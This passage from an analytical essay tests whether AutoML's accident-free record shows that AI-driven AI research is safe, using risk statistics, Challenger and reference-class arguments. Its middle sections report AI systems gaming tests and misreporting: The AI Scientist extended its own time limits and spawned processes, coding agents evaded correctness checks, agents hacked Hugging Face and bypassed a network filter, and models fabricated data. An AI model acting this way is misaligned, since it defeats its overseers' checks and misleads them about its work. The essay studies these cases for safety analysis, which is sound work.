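Two years later, Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues (2021), in *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training*, put the figure at 3.2 tons, a little less than three passengers' return flights between San Francisco and New York. The search had trained its candidates on a small substitute task, and people had scaled up only the winners. Strubell and colleagues had assumed full-size training throughout, which made their estimate 18.7 times too high even for an average organisation. Google's more efficient chips and data centres accounted for the rest of the gap.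 Most of the people who made the correction worked at Google, and one of them, David So, had led the search, so they had an interest in a low number, but they also had measurements that outsiders lacked. By their account, using the Evolved Transformer to train a single chatbot saved about 15 times what the search had emitted.

Strubell and colleagues also published a less famous estimate of the emissions from their own work. To develop one language-processing system, they ran 123 small grid searches over six months, with 4,789 training jobs in all. They estimated the emissions at 78,468 pounds, or about 36 tons. That is 11 times the corrected figure for Google's architecture search, although the two projects used different hardware. Ordinary tuning therefore does some harm, but the emissions give little reason to fear AI that improves AI, because any large computation would do the same kind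 of harm.

### When language models run the search

Three systems built since 2024 have used their freedom to write code against limits or tests that their designers set.

In 2024, Sakana AI released The AI Scientist, a system that uses language models to propose machine learning experiments, write and run the code, and write up the results. *The AI Scientist* (2024) reports that the system ran with little isolation from the rest of the computer. When some experiments exceeded the time limit, the system tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster. In one run, it wrote code that relaunched itself, and the number of processes grew until a person stepped in. In another, it saved a copy of the model after every training step and used nearly a terabyte of storage.

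Sakana AI's next such system, the AI CUDA Engineer, used language models to rewrite the low-level code that GPUs run to train or use a model. The company announced large speed-ups in February 2025. Outside programmers tested the published code and found that some of the gains were not real. Sakana AI then acknowledged that the system had exploited a flaw in the evaluation code that let some programs avoid the correctness check.

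The Darwin Gödel Machine, the coding agent that rewrites its own code, ran under tighter control. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025, *Darwin Gödel Machine*) kept each version in an isolated environment with a time limit and little network access, and archived the versions so people could trace every change. Over 80 rounds, the share of tasks solved on SWE-bench, a test made from real software problems, rose from 20% to 50%. The best agent scored 28.9% on a different coding test, against 14.2% for the original, so the gains were not specific to SWE-bench. Zhang and colleagues found no evidence of harmful or malicious behaviour.

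The gaming occurred in a side experiment meant to stop agents from claiming to have used tools they had not used. Sakana AI, some of whose researchers worked on the project, reported that one version of the agent removed the markers the checking code looked for, so the check recorded a success. The researchers found this by reading the stored code changes.

*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a sequel to the 2018 collection, presents 26 more anecdotes, 16 of them newly documented. It argues that language models have not eliminated score-gaming and can "supercharge" it. In one case, itself an example of AI improving AI, researchers trained an agent to play the dungeon game NetHack using rewards based on a language model's judgments of what looked like progress. The agent's task was to reach a character called the Oracle several levels down. It was scored as succeeding in 40%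 of games, where earlier methods had often failed, but it had stayed on the first level and eaten a mould that causes hallucinations, which made monsters look like other characters. The game's scoring code recorded a success when a monster next to the agent happened to look like the Oracle. Earlier algorithms had not found this trick, and the researchers suspected that the language model's guidance had made the search strong enough to find it.

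Language models can also be fooled. In the ACES system, one model wrote programming puzzles and another labelled the skills each puzzle required. The writer began to claim in comments that simple scripts needed advanced skills, and the labeller copied these claims. The researchers fixed this by hiding the comments from the labeller. These are again selected examples, so they show that stronger search can find new exploits, but not how often it does.

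The most serious events of 2026 are harder to classify. In July, several hundred OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking skills (METR, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...*, August 2026). In September, another OpenAI agent got past a network filter during a training run and queried an outside chatbot (Press Trust of India, *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, September 2026).

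The break-in caused real-world harm, but the agents were not designing or tuning a model, so it is not a clear case of AI improving AI. The September event belongs in the record if and only if ordinary training does.

### Small, visible and fixed

A defender of step 2 can accept nearly all of this and reply that the faults were small and that people noticed and fixed them. Any engineering field has problems like a crashed student program, a full disk or a withdrawn claim about speed. On this view, routine safety consists of finding and fixing minor faults before anyone gets hurt, and a record with no faults would be harder to believe.

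There is good evidence that the faults were small. The systems were often too weak to do much damage. *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist* (2025), an independent test, found that coding errors stopped the system from carrying out five of its twelve ideas. In another experiment, it was supposed to try four values of a setting but used the same one throughout. A program this limited seems to pose little threat even when it tries to give itself more time.

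But some faults were small only because the search was running in a simulator. In 1997 Robert Feldt evolved software to brake aircraft landing on a carrier, and near-perfect solutions appeared almost at once. They applied a force so large that its value overflowed in the simulator and became zero, which counted as a gentle landing. The same solutions would have applied that enormous force to a real aircraft.

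Dharna and colleagues retell a case involving real equipment. Researchers trained a neural network to control the hot plasma in a fusion reactor, and it held the plasma steady for two seconds by using magnetic coils intended for another purpose. The physicists were impressed but asked the team not to do it again because the strain might break the machine. The team removed those coils from the controller's options and retrained it. This was ordinary training, not AutoML, but it shows that the same kind of gaming can risk damage when a system controls physical equipment.

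It is less clear that the faults were visible, because both collections contain only the cases that somebody noticed. The NetHack result looked like a breakthrough until the researchers examined the games, and outsiders found the flaw in Sakana AI's speed-ups only after the company had published them. The security weakness took longer still to find. Zoph and Le's architecture search appeared in 2016, and five years later Pang and colleagues still described their study as the first, to their knowledge, on the risks of such searches.

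Researchers could usually fix these failures, though often not at the first attempt. Charles Ofria wanted to stop a population of simulated organisms from evolving to copy themselves faster. He tested each mutant separately and deleted any that copied itself faster than its parent. The organisms evolved to recognise the test by its inputs, which never changed, and stopped copying while it lasted. When Ofria varied the inputs, the organisms began to use their faster methods only some of the time, so many passed the test and copied faster afterwards. He succeeded only when he tracked copying rates down each line of descent. In another project, physicists asked for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, and the search put all the atoms at the same point. After the physicists corrected their energy model, the search continued, but its results broke another law of physics, and the physicists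 ended the collaboration.

All of these repairs needed a person who looked at the results and could change the score before the next run. Newer systems give people fewer chances to do this. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (2026) describes a version of The AI Scientist that no longer needs code templates written by people and moves from idea to experiment to finished paper without human intervention. This does not make the newer version dangerous, but earlier systems ran safely under a kind of supervision that developers are now removing.

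### Who would have recorded a harm

A lack of reported harms is evidence of safety only to the extent that people would have reported any harms that occurred. Catastrophes meet this condition, since people would investigate mass deaths even without an incident database.

Until 2018, researchers shared cases of gamed scores mostly by word of mouth, at conferences and within their own groups. Lehman and colleagues published a collection that year and knew of no earlier one, although programs had been designing neural networks since 1989. Researchers rarely published these cases because a search that exploits a bug usually doesn't answer the experiment's question. The researcher fixes the bug, reruns the experiment and publishes the second result.

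Real-world harms had no dedicated record either for most of that time. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of harms and near-harms involving AI, opened in 2020, about three decades after the first AutoML programs. Even now, a harm caused by AutoML would probably not be listed there as one. Suppose a tuning service picked a setting that made a video site recommend more dangerous material to teenagers. The news reports and the database entry would name the video site. Few people outside the company would know that a program had chosen the setting, and the engineers might not know whether the setting had caused the change. Legal reporting requirements are newer and narrower. Since January 2026, a California law has required the largest AI developers to report critical safety incidents to the state, but it covers only the most advanced models, not ordinary tuning services.

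Poor reporting can also make a harm look larger than it was. The estimate of 284 tons went uncorrected for nearly two years because the search paper had not stated its energy use, and outsiders had to guess. Patterson and colleagues concluded that researchers should measure and publish the energy use of their own large projects.

The gap is widest for the systems that matter most to the argument. In *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) surveyed 1,250 papers on AI systems that take part in their own improvement. In nearly all of them, people still checked the results or decided what to deploy. They note that work inside the leading companies is "only observable through what labs publish", so outsiders see the least of the field's most advanced work. Both collections of anecdotes relied heavily on researchers volunteering stories about their own mistakes, but a company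 that catches its internal research system gaming a test has no general duty to disclose it.

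## How much a record without accidents can show

Suppose step 2 is true without exception, and AutoML has never caused a serious accident. The observed accident rate is then zero, but the true rate could be higher, just as a coin that has landed heads three times in a row can still land tails. It is more useful to ask how high the true rate could be before a record without accidents would be surprising.

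### The rule of three

Let p be the chance of an accident in one trial, and suppose that there have been n independent trials. The chance that all of them pass without an accident is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls as p rises. The calculation finds the p at which that chance has dropped to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

p ≈ 3/n

The last line uses the approximation ln(1 − p) ≈ −p, which holds for small p. If the true rate were above 3/n, a record without accidents would have had less than a 5% chance of occurring. Statisticians call 3/n an upper 95% confidence bound and call the shortcut the rule of three.

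Hanley and Lippman-Hand explained the rule to doctors in a 1983 paper, *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* Winkler, Smith and Fryback revisit one of its examples in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (2002). Radiologists have long used a contrast agent that causes a serious reaction in about 15 of every 10,000 patients. The first report on a new agent covers 167 patients with no reactions. Under the rule, the upper bound on its reaction rate is 3/167, or 1.8%, twelve times the known rate for the old agent. The new agent may well be safer, but 167 patients are too few to show it, since the old agent would cause no serious reactions in a group that size about 78% of the time. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues made the same point to surgeons in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), when some surgeons were claiming zero deaths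 in their series of keyhole operations.

For AutoML, the simplest choice is to treat each year as a trial. Thirty years without an accident then give an upper bound of 3/30, or about 10%, on the yearly chance of an accident. The record is therefore compatible with a rate of about one accident a decade.

A defender of the track-record argument could fairly object that a year is an odd unit. Google's tuning service alone has tuned millions of objectives, so suppose that there have been a million searches. The bound is then 3 in a million per search, which sounds far more reassuring. Other units give other answers:

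| What counts as one trial | Trials so far | Upper 95% bound |
|---|---|---|
| Introducing a new search method | 5 | 45% per method |
| A year of AutoML | 30 | 10% per year |
| A search | 1,000,000 | 3 in a million per search |
| A trained model, at 100 per search | 100,000,000 | 3 in 100 million per model |

The counts are round numbers for illustration. The five methods are grid search, genetic algorithms, random search, Bayesian optimisation and learned controllers. The row for these methods uses the exact formula because the shortcut fails for so few trials.

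The figures for years and searches agree only if usage is steady. A million searches spread evenly over thirty years would be about 33,000 a year, and a risk of 3 in a million per search would then give about a 10% chance of an accident each year. If people run 200,000 searches next year, the same risk per search would mean 0.6 expected accidents and a 45% chance of at least one, so counting searches instead of years can make the coming year look worse.

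The choice of unit matters even more when someone applies the figure to a new kind of system. If a research-capable model spends a month improving another model, that month could count as one search, several thousand searches (one per experiment), or the first use of a new method. Depending on the unit, the same history gives a bound on the risk anywhere from 3 in a million to 45%. Statistical methods can't identify the right unit, because it depends on where the danger comes from. Training runs are the right unit if each one carries a small risk of its own, but if the risk comes mainly from giving a program abilities that earlier programs lacked, there have been only a handful of trials.

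A trial also counts only if an accident could have happened in it. Suppose that 999,000 of the million searches adjusted learning rates in ways that couldn't have hurt anybody, and that the other 1,000 could have done real damage. Then only those 1,000 count, and the bound on the accident rate for risky searches is 3 in 1,000.

### From a bound to a best estimate

The rule of three gives a pessimistic limit. To get a single best estimate, one needs to say what one believed before seeing the record. In the eighteenth century Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed starting from complete ignorance, with every value of p between 0 and 1 equally likely. After n trials without an accident, the weight on each value is proportional to (1 − p)ⁿ, and the average of p under those weights is

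∫ p(1 − p)ⁿ dp ÷ ∫ (1 − p)ⁿ dp = 1/(n + 2)

where both integrals run from 0 to 1. This is the rule of succession. After 30 safe years it gives a chance of 1/32, or about 3%, that the next year brings an accident. After a million safe searches, it gives about one in a million for the next search.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, applied the rule to software, asking how far engineers should trust a development method that has always worked. They also gave a version for a program that runs continuously. If the program has run for a time t₀ without failing, and the observer knows nothing else about it, the chance that it runs for a further time t without failing is t₀/(t₀ + t). By this formula, which gives one half when t equals t₀, thirty years of AutoML without an accident would justify only 50% confidence in another thirty.

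That conclusion seems too pessimistic because Laplace's rule starts from too high a risk. Before any trials, it gives a 50% chance of an accident in the first year. Nobody in 1989 had reason to think that a program for choosing network connections was as likely as not to cause a disaster by 1990.

Winkler and colleagues show that the choice of starting point matters more than usual when the count is zero. Statisticians have several standard ways of representing ignorance, which give nearly the same answer when there is plenty of data but different answers when there are no events. For the 30 safe years, Laplace's choice gives 1/32, another common choice gives 1/62, and a third gives exactly zero. Winkler and colleagues conclude that no such analysis can be called objective, and that people should state what they know. In the contrast-agent example, a doctor might expect the new agent to be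 about as risky as the old one and be 95% sure that it is no more than five times as risky. After 167 patients without a reaction, that doctor's estimate is 0.022%, with an upper bound of 0.11%, a sixteenth of the bound from the rule of three.

The old AutoML programs look very safe, but their record without accidents adds little evidence of that. Suppose someone in 1989 put the chance of a catastrophe from such programs at one in a million per year, because they could only choose from a preset list of options, and held that belief as firmly as if it rested on a million years without a catastrophe. Thirty more such years would lower the estimate only to 1 in 1,000,030, so almost all of this person's confidence would still come from knowing how the programs work.

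Ignoring such knowledge and using the higher bound can lead people to underestimate a danger. Winkler and colleagues give an example. The newborn daughter of one of them, James Smith, was the first baby to test positive for a rare metabolic disorder in a screening programme, after about 13,000 correct negatives. Her parents needed to know whether the result was a false alarm. The rule of three puts the false-alarm rate at no more than 3/13,000, and using that figure gives a 1.8% chance that she had the disorder. The researchers' own best estimate of the false-alarm rate was lower, and it gives a 5.3% chance, nearly three times as high.

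Similarly, anyone who takes 10% a year as AutoML's actual accident rate could find a new AI system with a 5% risk attractive by comparison. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns against this use of the rule, because it is incoherent to compare a pessimistic figure for one option with a realistic figure for another.

### What the calculations take for granted

These formulas all assume that the trials are independent, that each carries the same risk, and that conditions stay the same, but AutoML's history fits none of these assumptions well.

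Trials are not independent when they share a cause. A million jobs on one company's tuning service run the same code on similar machines under the same engineers, so they give much less information about tuning software in general than a million jobs on separately written programs would. If the jobs come in groups of a thousand, and each group would either go wrong as a whole or not at all, the effective number of trials is a thousand, and the bound rises from 3 in a million to 3 in a thousand.

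The assumption of equal risk fails when the next case belongs to a different population from the earlier ones. Littlewood and Strigini distinguish this problem from sampling error, which shrinks with more trials. A larger sample does not show that a new product belongs to the same population as the old ones. They ask whether building an automatic landing system is similar to building a fly-by-wire system, in which computers pass on the pilot's commands, and answer that nobody has a convincing way to measure such similarity for software. The next section considers whether research-capable models are similar enough to AutoML.

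A program's reliability can change with the conditions it runs in, even if the program stays the same. Littlewood and Strigini point out that the same operating system can be far more reliable at one site than at another, and that engineers had no method for predicting reliability in one environment from tests in a different one. AutoML's record was built mostly under human supervision, so it likewise gives little information about systems that run without supervision.

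### Why very low risks need very long records

Society tolerates some kinds of accident at a rate of 3% a year but would not tolerate others at a thousandth of that rate. The usual requirement for critical systems on airliners is less than one catastrophic failure in a billion (10⁹) hours of operation. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over thirty years.

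By Littlewood and Strigini's formula, an observer who starts with no knowledge needs a billion hours without failure, or about 114,000 years, to have only even odds that the next billion will also be free of failure. Prior knowledge can make up for a shorter test, but it then has to supply nearly all of the confidence. An engineer who wants to show that a system will probably run for a million hours without failure, but can test it for only a thousand, must essentially believe in the million hours before the test begins.

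The rule of three leads to the same conclusion for AI. Suppose people would accept at most a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of an accident that killed millions (an invented threshold). Showing from the record alone that the risk is that low would take 3 ÷ 0.0001, or 30,000, accident-free years.

Serious software faults can go unnoticed for a very long time. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in every 5,000 years of running. A single copy of a program with one such fault would have a better than 99% chance of running for thirty years without an error from it. A long run of success can also end abruptly. The Bell telephone switches in the United States reportedly met a limit of three minutes' downtime a year until a large outage in January 1990.

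Computing has become much cheaper since then. In *"Validation of ultra-high dependability…" – 20 years on*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) accept that engineers can now run enormous numbers of simulated tests. The main doubt then shifts from the number of tests to the test set-up, including whether engineers can trust the software that judges each result. The same doubt applies to AutoML, where searches are plentiful but a harm could easily have gone unrecorded. They also object to readers who credit them with a fixed numerical limit on what anyone can show. The limit depends on the system and the available evidence, and safety-related software ranges from a few lines of code in a nuclear plant to the vast linked systems of air traffic control. Engineers can therefore have more confidence in a simple tuning program that they can read from end to end than its hours of running would justify.

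### Past success at NASA

The space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart shortly after launch in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. The physicist Richard Feynman served on the commission that investigated. His appendix to its report, *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, compared estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle on any one flight. Working engineers put it at roughly 1 in 100, and managers at 1 in 100,000. At the managers' figure, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one.

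Shuttles had flown 24 times before that launch without losing a crew. The chance of 24 safe flights in a row was 79% if the engineers were right and over 99.9% if the managers were. The record was therefore about what either group would have expected, although their estimates of the risk differed by a factor of a thousand. Experience with other rockets was more informative. Of nearly 2,900 earlier flights of solid-fuel rockets, 121 had failed, and Feynman thought that even careful selection and inspection could not bring the failure rate down to 1 in 1,000.

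The shuttle's record also contained warnings. On several earlier flights, hot gas had eroded the rubber rings that sealed the joints of its booster rockets. The worst erosion had gone a third of the way to the depth at which a ring failed in tests, and officials described this as a safety factor of three. Feynman replied that if a bridge beam cracks a third of the way through under the load the bridge was meant to carry, the design has failed, even though the bridge is still standing. "Erosion was not something from which safety can be inferred," he wrote. Officials treated each flight that survived a problem as a reason to fly with it again, and Feynman compared this to taking comfort from the first shot in Russian roulette.

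Feynman found that the rules for the main engines had loosened in a similar way. The aviation authority counted a crack in a turbine blade as a failure. After cracks appeared in many blades, the claim became that only a complete fracture should count. "With this definition no engine has yet failed," Feynman wrote. AutoML's record is likewise clean only if the definition of failure excludes the searches that scored well without doing the intended task and the research system that edited its own time limit.

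Whether those cases resemble the eroded rings depends on how well people understand them. Feynman objected that NASA didn't know why the erosion varied from flight to flight, so it couldn't rule out a much worse case. When Karl Sims's simulated creatures scored well by falling over, he knew why, and nothing worse could have happened inside his simulator. In such cases the comparison with *Challenger* is unfair to AutoML. The comparison fits better when a system does something its designers didn't expect and they argue that they can leave it alone because it has done no damage.

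One point in Feynman's appendix also supports the track-record argument. He wrote that if the failure rate is not very small, a reasonable number of flights should show troubles and near failures as well as actual failures. People have found many gamed scores in AutoML but no near-catastrophes. The lack of near-catastrophes suggests a low failure rate for the older programs, and is better evidence of one than the lack of accidents alone.

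### Disasters that leave nobody to record them

An accident that killed everybody could never appear in anyone's records, because nobody would be left to count it. Observation selection is the bias that can arise when the evidence a person could have depends on that person having survived.

Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, illustrate the effect with a giant volcanic eruption. Let P be the chance that one occurs in a given period and Q the chance that humanity survives it. Take P = 0.5 and Q = 0.1, and imagine 200 planets like Earth. Eruptions strike 100 of them, and people survive on ten of those. The survivors on those ten planets, together with the people on the 100 planets that had no eruption, make 110 populations who can look into their past. Only ten of them, or one in eleven, will find an eruption there. The true chance was one in two, so it is 5.5 times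 as high as the share of survivors who find an eruption. The general formula for this overconfidence factor is

(1 − P + PQ) / Q

The factor depends heavily on how deadly the event is. It grows without limit as Q approaches zero, and Ćirković and colleagues conclude that history can give no confidence about events that would certainly end humanity. When Q is 1, everyone survives, the factor is also 1, and there is no bias. An AutoML accident that crashed a power grid, or even killed ten thousand people, would leave almost everybody alive to report it, so observation selection gives no reason to distrust the record for accidents of that size.

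The bias once seemed to undermine a well-known safety argument. In 1983 the physicists Hut and Rees considered whether particle colliders might trigger a collapse of space. They argued that cosmic rays have been causing more violent collisions for about 4.5 billion years and that the Earth and the Moon are still here. Ćirković and colleagues object that any physicist making the argument was bound to find the Earth still here. Tegmark and Bostrom avoided the problem by reasoning from the ages of planets. If cosmic disasters were frequent, a planet that formed as late as ours would be unusual. They also found the risk tiny.

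Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, argues that there was no problem to avoid. Ćirković and colleagues are right that survivors will tend to have had fewer eruptions than the true rate would suggest. But long survival is itself evidence that the true rate is low, and in his analysis the two effects cancel. For example, suppose people look back over eleven periods and find one eruption, which they had a 10% chance of surviving. If the true rate were one in two per period, the chance of exactly one eruption followed by survival would be 0.05%. If it were one in eleven, the chance would be 3.9%, so the evidence favours the lower rate by about 72 to one. The 10% chance of survival multiplies both figures, so it does not affect the comparison.

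Thomas also imagines a Martian who studies Earth's history from a safe distance. Unlike humans, she could have discovered that humanity had died out. But if she and they know the same facts about the eruptions, he sees no reason for their estimates to differ. His argument relies on a principle about how people should reason when the number of observers depends on chance, and he expects some philosophers to dispute it.

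The disagreement makes little practical difference to the track-record argument. If Ćirković and colleagues are right, humanity's survival so far is no evidence about the risk of extinction from AutoML. If Thomas is right, survival counts like any other clean record, but thirty years of it only put an upper bound of 10% a year on that risk, which is too high to be reassuring.

### What each side expected to see

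A record can still favour one theory over another without fixing a rate. The comments under Thomas Woodside's 2022 post on AI increasing AI progress contain a dispute of this kind. It concerned "takeoff", meaning the transition from AI that helps people with research to AI that far exceeds them. In a fast takeoff, AI systems that work on themselves improve explosively over a short period. In a slow takeoff, AI takes over research bit by bit, and progress speeds up over years. (Supporters of a slow takeoff also tend to expect growth that is faster than exponential, so "slow" is relative.)

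One commenter argued from Bayes' rule, which is used to revise probabilities in light of evidence, that Woodside's examples should shift people towards the slow model. AI was already improving AI, and no explosion had followed. The slow model predicted this outcome, while the fast model made it less likely by giving some chance of an explosion by then.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who said he about half believed in fast takeoff, replied that no model of fast takeoff had predicted an explosion from such minor gains in productivity. In his view, the fast and slow models had both predicted a world that looked like 2022, so that outcome was not evidence for one over the other.

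The two positions differ over a single number, the probability L that the fast model gave to what people had seen by 2022. Start from even odds, and suppose that the slow model gave those observations a probability of 1. Then

P(fast | record) = 0.5L / (0.5L + 0.5) = L / (L + 1)

If Kokotajlo was right and L, the probability of a quiet record under the fast model, was about 95%, the record lowers the probability of the fast model from 50% to about 49%. If L was 50%, the fast model's probability falls to about 33%. It falls to 10% only if L was about 11%, which would mean that believers in a fast takeoff had thought one about 89% likely by 2022.

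Another reply in the thread argued for a lower L. On a fast model, AI should make fewer visible contributions to research before the explosion, so each one is slight evidence against that model. Kokotajlo doubted this because the models differ in how sharply progress will accelerate, not in how high it should be beforehand. He added that the evidence would be weak even if the point were correct.

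We can't look up the value of L, because supporters of the fast model had written down few concrete predictions. This makes it hard to prove that the model failed, but it also lets its supporters decide afterwards that nothing had surprised them. Kokotajlo agreed that they should have tried harder to make predictions, though he said he had found it difficult. He had spent about an hour with Paul Christiano and Ajeya Cotra, two researchers who favour the slow model, looking for events in the following five years on which they disagreed, and it had not been easy.

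His reply seems right for the systems on Woodside's list, because an explosion that requires AI to do most of the research would not start with a program that chooses filter sizes. But L has to be re-estimated as automation advances, because a quiet decade in which AI systems did most AI research would be much harder to reconcile with a fast model.

Even a large shift towards slow takeoff would not establish step 4, because a slow takeoff can also end badly. The same formula applies to estimates of harm. The two people described earlier both start with a 30% estimate that research-capable models will cause serious harm when they improve AI. The one whose estimate falls to 29% after learning about AutoML thinks that, even if such models are dangerous, the older programs had about a 95% chance of a clean record. For the other's estimate to fall to 3%, that chance has to be only 7%. This person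 must believe that if research-capable models are dangerous, programs that tuned learning rates would almost certainly have caused a disaster already.

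## Whether research-capable models are the same kind of system

Step 3 of the track-record argument is that research-capable models are the same kind of system as AutoML programs. The usual reply is that AutoML programs were narrow, and none of the options they could choose could hurt anyone. On this view, people have to estimate the risk of research-capable models from other evidence.

### One system, many classes

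Suppose an insurer wants to know the chance that a 50-year-old man who smokes and runs marathons will live to 80. Smokers have a lower survival rate than 50-year-old men in general, and marathon runners have a higher one. He belongs to all three groups, and the insurer can't tell from the rates alone which one to use. Philosophers call this the reference class problem.

Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argued that the reference class problem affects every account of probability informative enough to guide decisions, although people often treat it as a difficulty only for those who define probability as a frequency. In his view, a probability is always relative to a condition, so "the chance that a man lives to 80" is incomplete until someone adds "given that he smokes" or "given that he runs". Adding the condition makes clear what the number means, but an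 insurer still has to decide which condition to use.

A research-capable model that spends a month improving another model belongs with programs that tune other programs, which have a long and uneventful history. It also belongs with programs that write and run code and with agents that can use the internet, which have shorter and more eventful histories.

*Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* argues that statistical tools can reduce the problem for someone who makes predictions about many individuals, but can't solve it for a single individual. An insurer with a million customers can check which groupings predicted deaths well. There is no large collection of past technologies that took over their own research, so we can't check which groupings predict how such technologies turn out.

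### Bismuth and wax

The philosopher John Norton offers a way to choose. If a chemist melts a few samples of the element bismuth and they all melt at 271°C, she can safely conclude that all bismuth does. If a few samples of wax melt at 91°C, she can't conclude the same about all wax, although the two inferences have the same form.

Norton (2003), in *A Material Theory of Induction*, attributes the difference to chemistry. Samples of an element generally have the same physical properties, while "wax" names various mixtures of hydrocarbons. He concludes that no universal rule separates good generalisations from bad ones, and that each good one depends on facts about its own subject. He summarises this as "All induction is local." Even the fact about elements has exceptions, since sulphur comes in several forms with different melting points.

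The inference "AutoML programs have been safe, so AI that improves AI is safe" has the same form as both of the chemist's inferences. Whether it is more like the bismuth inference depends on why the programs were safe. Their record carries over to research-capable models if they were safe because of something that all AI that improves AI has in common, but not if they were safe because of limits that the new models lack.

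*The Facts of the Matter* (2022) argues, against Norton's theory, that the main disputes about induction depend on judgments about its proper standards and aims, not on facts about the case. The same may be true of AutoML, since two people could agree on every fact about the old programs and still disagree about how closely a new system must resemble them before anyone relies on their record. Peden (2021), in *Does the Dome Defeat the Material Theory of Induction?*, discusses Richard Dawid's objection that some reasonable inferences seem to have no local fact supporting them. This objection is less of a problem for AutoML, because engineers know in detail how the programs work and can look for the facts that kept them safe.

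### Five limits on a tuning program

The table compares a Bayesian hyperparameter search with a research-capable model on five properties that affect how much harm a system can do.

| Property | Bayesian hyperparameter search | Research-capable model |
|---|---|---|
| What it can propose | Values within ranges that people listed | Anything it can write as text or code |
| Who sets the goal | A person names one number to raise or lower | A person describes a goal in words, and the model chooses the steps towards it |
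| What it can act on beyond its scores | Nothing | Files, other programs, computing time and sometimes the internet |
| Whether it can represent its own evaluation | No, it only receives a number | Yes, it can read the scoring code and reason about it |
| Whether people can read its output | Yes, it is a short list of values | Partly, but there is a lot of it and it can mislead |

Snoek and colleagues had a program tune an image-recognition network by choosing nine numbers. The worst possible choice would have produced a network that learned nothing and wasted some computing time. Because every option was harmless, nobody had to predict what the program would choose. A code-writing model is different because people can't check in advance everything it might propose.

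A tuning program's goal is a single number, which leaves it nothing to interpret. A research-capable model asked to find a better training method has to decide what to try and what counts as a result. SciIntegrity-Bench (Chen et al.) puts models in research situations where the only correct response is to admit failure. Seven leading models failed to do so in 34.2% of cases. When the data for a study were missing, all seven made up data, and they differed only in whether they disclosed it. Reducing the pressure to finish the task made undisclosed fabrication much less common, but the models still made up the data. A Bayesian search can't do this because it has no way to write data.

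An AutoML system also can't open a file or contact another computer, so any mistake it makes ends up in the next configuration. This limit works even if all the others fail. A research-capable model needs wider access to do its job, which makes it harder to control. Chen and colleagues report an argument that inputs that influence an agent can also reach any control inside the software environment where the agent runs. An agent with enough access to that environment could therefore change its own guardrails, and the proposed remedy is to keep the controls somewhere it can't reach.

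A search that receives only a score can't plan to change the scoring method, but it can find a flaw in the scoring by chance, as the search that bred Ofria's simulated organisms did. A research-capable model can read the scoring code and find a flaw without thousands of failed attempts.

The same ability can also make a system more reliable. Chen and colleagues describe A-Evolve-Training, in which an AI system ran the later stages of training for a model with 30 billion weights. Over several weeks and four rounds, it chose data and training recipes, launched the runs, read the results and decided what to keep, all without human intervention. Partway through, its internal score kept rising while performance on the outside target stayed the same. The system detected this and began to treat a high internal score as evidence against a candidate, whereas an ordinary Bayesian search would have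 kept raising the misleading score. It finished with 0.86 on a public leaderboard, against 0.87 for the best human entry.

Finally, an expert can read nine numbers in a few seconds and ask why the learning rate is so small. Inspection can still miss problems, since a searched network can have security weaknesses that aren't obvious from its design. Research papers are also readable, but they can give a reader the wrong idea of what happened. In ResearchArena, another test that Chen and colleagues describe, coding agents carried out whole research projects. Automated reviewers that saw only the manuscripts scored the best agent's papers as high as the average human submission to ICLR, a leading machine learning conference. Human reviews, and automated reviews that also considered the code and results, showed that those scores were too generous.

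None of these differences makes a system dangerous by itself. A chatbot without tools, for example, can propose any action but has almost no way to carry it out. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) is likewise concerned with a combination of properties, such as working in many fields, using outside tools and carrying out long sequences of actions, and doesn't treat any one of them as enough for a catastrophe.

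Nearly every AutoML program had all five limits, so the record can't show which ones kept people safe. Either the limits on what a program could act on or the limits on what it could propose may have been enough on their own. Systems with only some of the limits are more informative.

### AutoML-Zero and autoresearch

AutoML-Zero (Real et al., 2020) used an evolutionary method to search over whole learning algorithms. Each candidate was a small program with three parts, which set up a memory, made predictions and learned from examples. People supplied basic mathematical operations but not neural networks or backpropagation. The search found both, and on harder tasks it found other techniques that people had already invented, such as averaging a model's weights over time.

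AutoML-Zero searched for new learning algorithms, which is hardly a narrow task, but it was harmless because its building blocks only did arithmetic on numbers in a small memory, and no sequence of them could open a file. GenProg only repaired bugs, but its candidate programs could delete files, and one of them did. The size of the search space is therefore a poor guide to danger, which depends on what a candidate can do when somebody runs it.

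AutoML-Zero searched for whole learning algorithms, so critics can't explain AutoML's entire record by saying that it only adjusted settings. But AutoML-Zero doesn't show that every such search is safe, because it built its algorithms from basic mathematical operations. A research-capable model writes its algorithms in an ordinary programming language, which can also delete files and send messages.

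Autoresearch, which the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy released in March 2026, is the opposite case because it gives a general agent a narrow task. Of the project's three main files, one holds a person's instructions to the agent in plain English. Another holds the model and its training code, and the agent may change anything in it, from the learning rate to the architecture. The agent may not edit the third, which holds the training data routines and the evaluation. It also may not install new software packages, according to the programming blog techntrek (2026).

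Each experiment trains a small language model for five minutes and measures how well it predicts text it hasn't seen. Garry's List's *Karpathy Just Turned One GPU Into a Research Lab* reports that the agent runs about 12 experiments an hour, or roughly 100 overnight, and saves the changes that help. Snoek's program did much the same job in 2012.

The limits are different, though. An agent that can edit files can edit the evaluation file unless the computer blocks it, so a rule against doing so may depend on the agent's obedience. The agent can also read the evaluation code. On the other hand, after 100 overnight experiments, a person can inspect every saved change in a single file, which is easier than checking a research paper.

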